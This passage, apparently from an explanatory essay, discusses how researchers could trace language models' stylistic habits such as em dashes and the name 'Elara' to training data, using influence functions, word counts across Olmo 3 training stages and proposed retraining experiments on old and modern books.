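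To check the ranking, the researchers removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained the model. Its loss on four test continuations rose more than when they removed passages chosen by other methods. A test that took less compute suggested that stylistic influence is spread over many passages. Training the model for one more step on the top passage changed the probability of a continuation by 98 per cent on average, while a step on the top 20 changed it by 471 per cent. But for a model trained on Wikipedia, the top passage had a larger effect than the top 20 together.

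The study is about authors' styles, though, and style is hard to separate from subject in its results. In the published example, the model was given a sentence from a Civil War novel and wrote a battlefield scene, and the top-ranked passage was another battlefield scene from the same novel. The words that contributed most included "I", but also "flag" and "bullets".

A search that starts from a single answer is likely to rank training texts mostly by subject. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that shared tokens account for much of the measured influence in small models. If the answer is a gardening essay that contains six dashes, the highest scores will probably go to other texts on gardening, whether or not they use dashes.

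Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, offer a way around this. They replace the answer in the formula with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, and score training examples by how much they strengthen that direction. They mention stylistic traits as a possible use, but the traits they tested were "evil" and sycophancy. On all four datasets, removing the examples their method ranked highest reduced the evil trait more than the alternatives did. A simplified version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. At that speed, scoring 9.7 billion documents one after another would still take about 17 years.

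For em dashes, a simpler method would be to write pairs of sentences that differ only in having a dash or a comma, then use influence functions to calculate which training documents make the dash more likely. Adding up the scores by source would give a rough estimate of how much old books, news and forums each contribute. No published study appears to have done this for any tic. The method would also miss the contribution of the reward in preference training, because influence functions divide credit only among training texts.

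### How to test a source by retraining

A direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their corpus contains the suspected source. Researchers should replace the source with the same amount of other text, so that both corpora are the same size. Both models should start from the same parameters and train on the shared documents in the same order, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Repeating the comparison with several sets of starting parameters shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

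Both models then need post-training with the same example answers, reward model and settings. Counting the feature before and after post-training shows whether the source creates a difference between the models and whether that difference survives. Goedecke's explanation holds only if readers would notice the difference in the post-trained models' answers.

Removing one source from the training data may not reveal its effect if another source has the same feature. If old novels and modern novels both lead a model to put a dash before an afterthought, removing either collection may change little. Researchers would then need to train a model with neither collection. The number of models grows quickly with the number of sources, and testing every combination of five would require 32.

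### Following "Elara" through the procedure

Nobody has taken a tic through all these steps, but published counts cover the first few for the name "Elara". For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories from bare requests such as "Write a story". They then counted how often common words from the stories appear in modern novels and in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives uses per million words.

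| Text | "Elara" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Novels published 2007–2021 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining, fiction | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining, other text | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Olmo 3 post-training, fiction | 108 | 10.1 |
| Olmo 3 post-training, other text | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The first step is to confirm that models overuse the feature, which is beyond doubt here. The second is to search the corpus for it. "Elara" is 90 times as common in post-training stories as in pretraining fiction, so post-training is the most likely source. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in post-training stories, which does little to explain why about half of the models' stories contain one.

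Even "Elara" is too rare in the training data to explain how often models use it. A model that drew only on the post-training stories would use the name 108 times per million words, about a tenth of the observed rate. The comparison is imperfect because the training data are Olmo 3's, while the observed rate comes from stories written by a version of OLMo and three commercial models whose training data are secret. The average over all post-training stories may also be the wrong figure to use. Most of these stories come from real chatbot conversations, and many are fan fiction. A request that names no characters may lead the model to draw on a much smaller group of stories in which "Elara" is more common. Counting the name only in training stories that answer such requests would test this.

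The third step is to compare the training stages. Hamilton and Mimno selected 11 typical words, including "Elara", "Elias" and "lighthouse". At least one of them appears in 3.0 per cent of the stories used for SFT, 8.0 per cent of those used for DPO and 10.9 per cent of those used for reinforcement learning. For DPO, they counted only the preferred stories, 548 of which contain at least one of the words. They would also need to count the rejected stories to know whether training rewarded the words. Hypothetically, if 540 rejected stories also contained one, the preference data would favour the words only slightly, whereas if 270 did, it would favour them strongly.

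Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, which leaves harmless stories about lighthouse keepers. This could be part of the explanation. But the 11 words appear in 3.8 per cent of the post-training stories and 88.3 per cent of the generated ones, and avoidance alone could produce that increase only if a model avoided 99.5 per cent of the stories without the words. Plenty of those must be harmless too, so something else probably strengthens the preference, such as the sharpening that preference training can cause.

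The fourth step would be an influence estimate, to find the post-training examples that most raise the probability of "Her name was Elara" relative to "Her name was Sarah". Researchers could then test the result by retraining. The version needing the least compute would post-train the Olmo 3 base model twice, once on the original stories and once with "Elara" replaced in every story by names that are common in novels. Everything else would stay the same.

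If the first model almost never wrote "Elara", the post-training stories would be the source. If it still used the name often, either post-training would be amplifying the small amount in the pretraining data, or the reward would favour the name for some other reason. Even if the stories were the source, the experiment wouldn't show how "Elara" got into them. Chatbots probably wrote many of them, so tracing the name further would require those chatbots' training data.

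### An experiment for the old-books explanation

The same approach could test whether training on old books causes models to overuse em dashes. A good experiment would change only one property of the training text at a time, whereas comparing Talkie with its web-trained twin changes several at once.

Researchers could train models with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Four fifths of every corpus would be the same web pages, archived before 2022 to keep out chatbot text. The remaining fifth would come in four versions. The table shows the em dash rates that the weighted average predicts for text generated without a prompt. The predictions use the earlier figures of 0.58 em dashes per 1,000 words for the web, 2.6 for modern books and 3.5 for books from around 1860.

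| Remaining fifth of the corpus | Expected em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| More web pages | 0.58 |
| Modern books | 0.98 |
| Books from 1850–1869 | 1.16 |
| The same old books, with other marks in place of dashes | 0.46 |

The last version separates the dashes from everything else about old prose. If a model trained on it still used more dashes than the weighted average predicts, the habit would have to come from another feature of that prose, such as long, interrupted sentences.

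The two sets of books should contain the same mix of fiction and non-fiction, and the same OCR software should read both. All forms of the dash should become em dashes before training, so that typography doesn't affect the counts. Dates need checking because a library may list a recent reprint of *Jane Eyre* as a modern book. The web pages will also contain old novels and quotations from them. An infini-gram index of the old books could be used to find and remove long matches.

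There are enough old books for this experiment, which needs 4 billion tokens. If the Harvard collection's 102,182 volumes from 1850 to 1869 are of average length for the collection, they contain about 25 billion tokens, though fewer than half may be in English. The collection's volumes from 1930 or later contain only about 6 billion tokens in all languages, so researchers would probably have to license modern books.

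The researchers would then post-train every model twice in the same way, except that one reward would ignore dashes and the other would slightly favour them. They would count dashes before and after post-training, at a temperature of 1, in unprompted text and in essays, emails and stories written to the same prompts. They should train at least three models per corpus from different starting points. The expected difference between old and modern books is small, about 180 dashes per million words, and dashes cluster within texts, so the models trained on each corpus would need to generate several million words.

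The competing explanations predict different results:

- If Goedecke is right, the models trained on old books should use far more dashes in ordinary essays than those trained on modern books, even after post-training. Replacing the dashes in the old books should remove most of the difference.
- If edited prose of any period is responsible, both sets of books should raise the rate by similar amounts compared with the web pages.
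- If post-training sets the rate, models that received the same reward should end up with similar rates whatever their corpus, and the reward that favours dashes should raise all of them.

If, as Freeburg argues, post-training strengthens or weakens a tendency that comes from the corpus, the reward that favours dashes should preserve the differences between the corpora and widen them in absolute terms. The formula for preference training suggests that if the reward for a dash is the same for every model, it multiplies the odds of a dash by about the same factor. Models trained on old books would then still use roughly 18 per cent more dashes than those trained on modern ones, which is far too little to explain a tenfold increase.

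The lead could be much larger, though. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with maths problems, extra copies of one dataset made no visible difference until reinforcement learning made its format dominant. If something similar happened with dashes, old books would matter much more than the weighted average suggests. Counting dashes in a corpus or in a base model's output can't rule this out, which is the best reason to run the experiment.

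The cost would be modest for a well-funded laboratory. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each model would need roughly 80 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Pretraining all 12 would take about 1,000 hours, compared with the 5,700 that Dai and colleagues needed for their 270 much smaller models. Post-training and generating the texts would add to this.

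A clear lead for old books would show that they can cause the habit, but not that they caused it in GPT-4o, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many old books it trained the model on.
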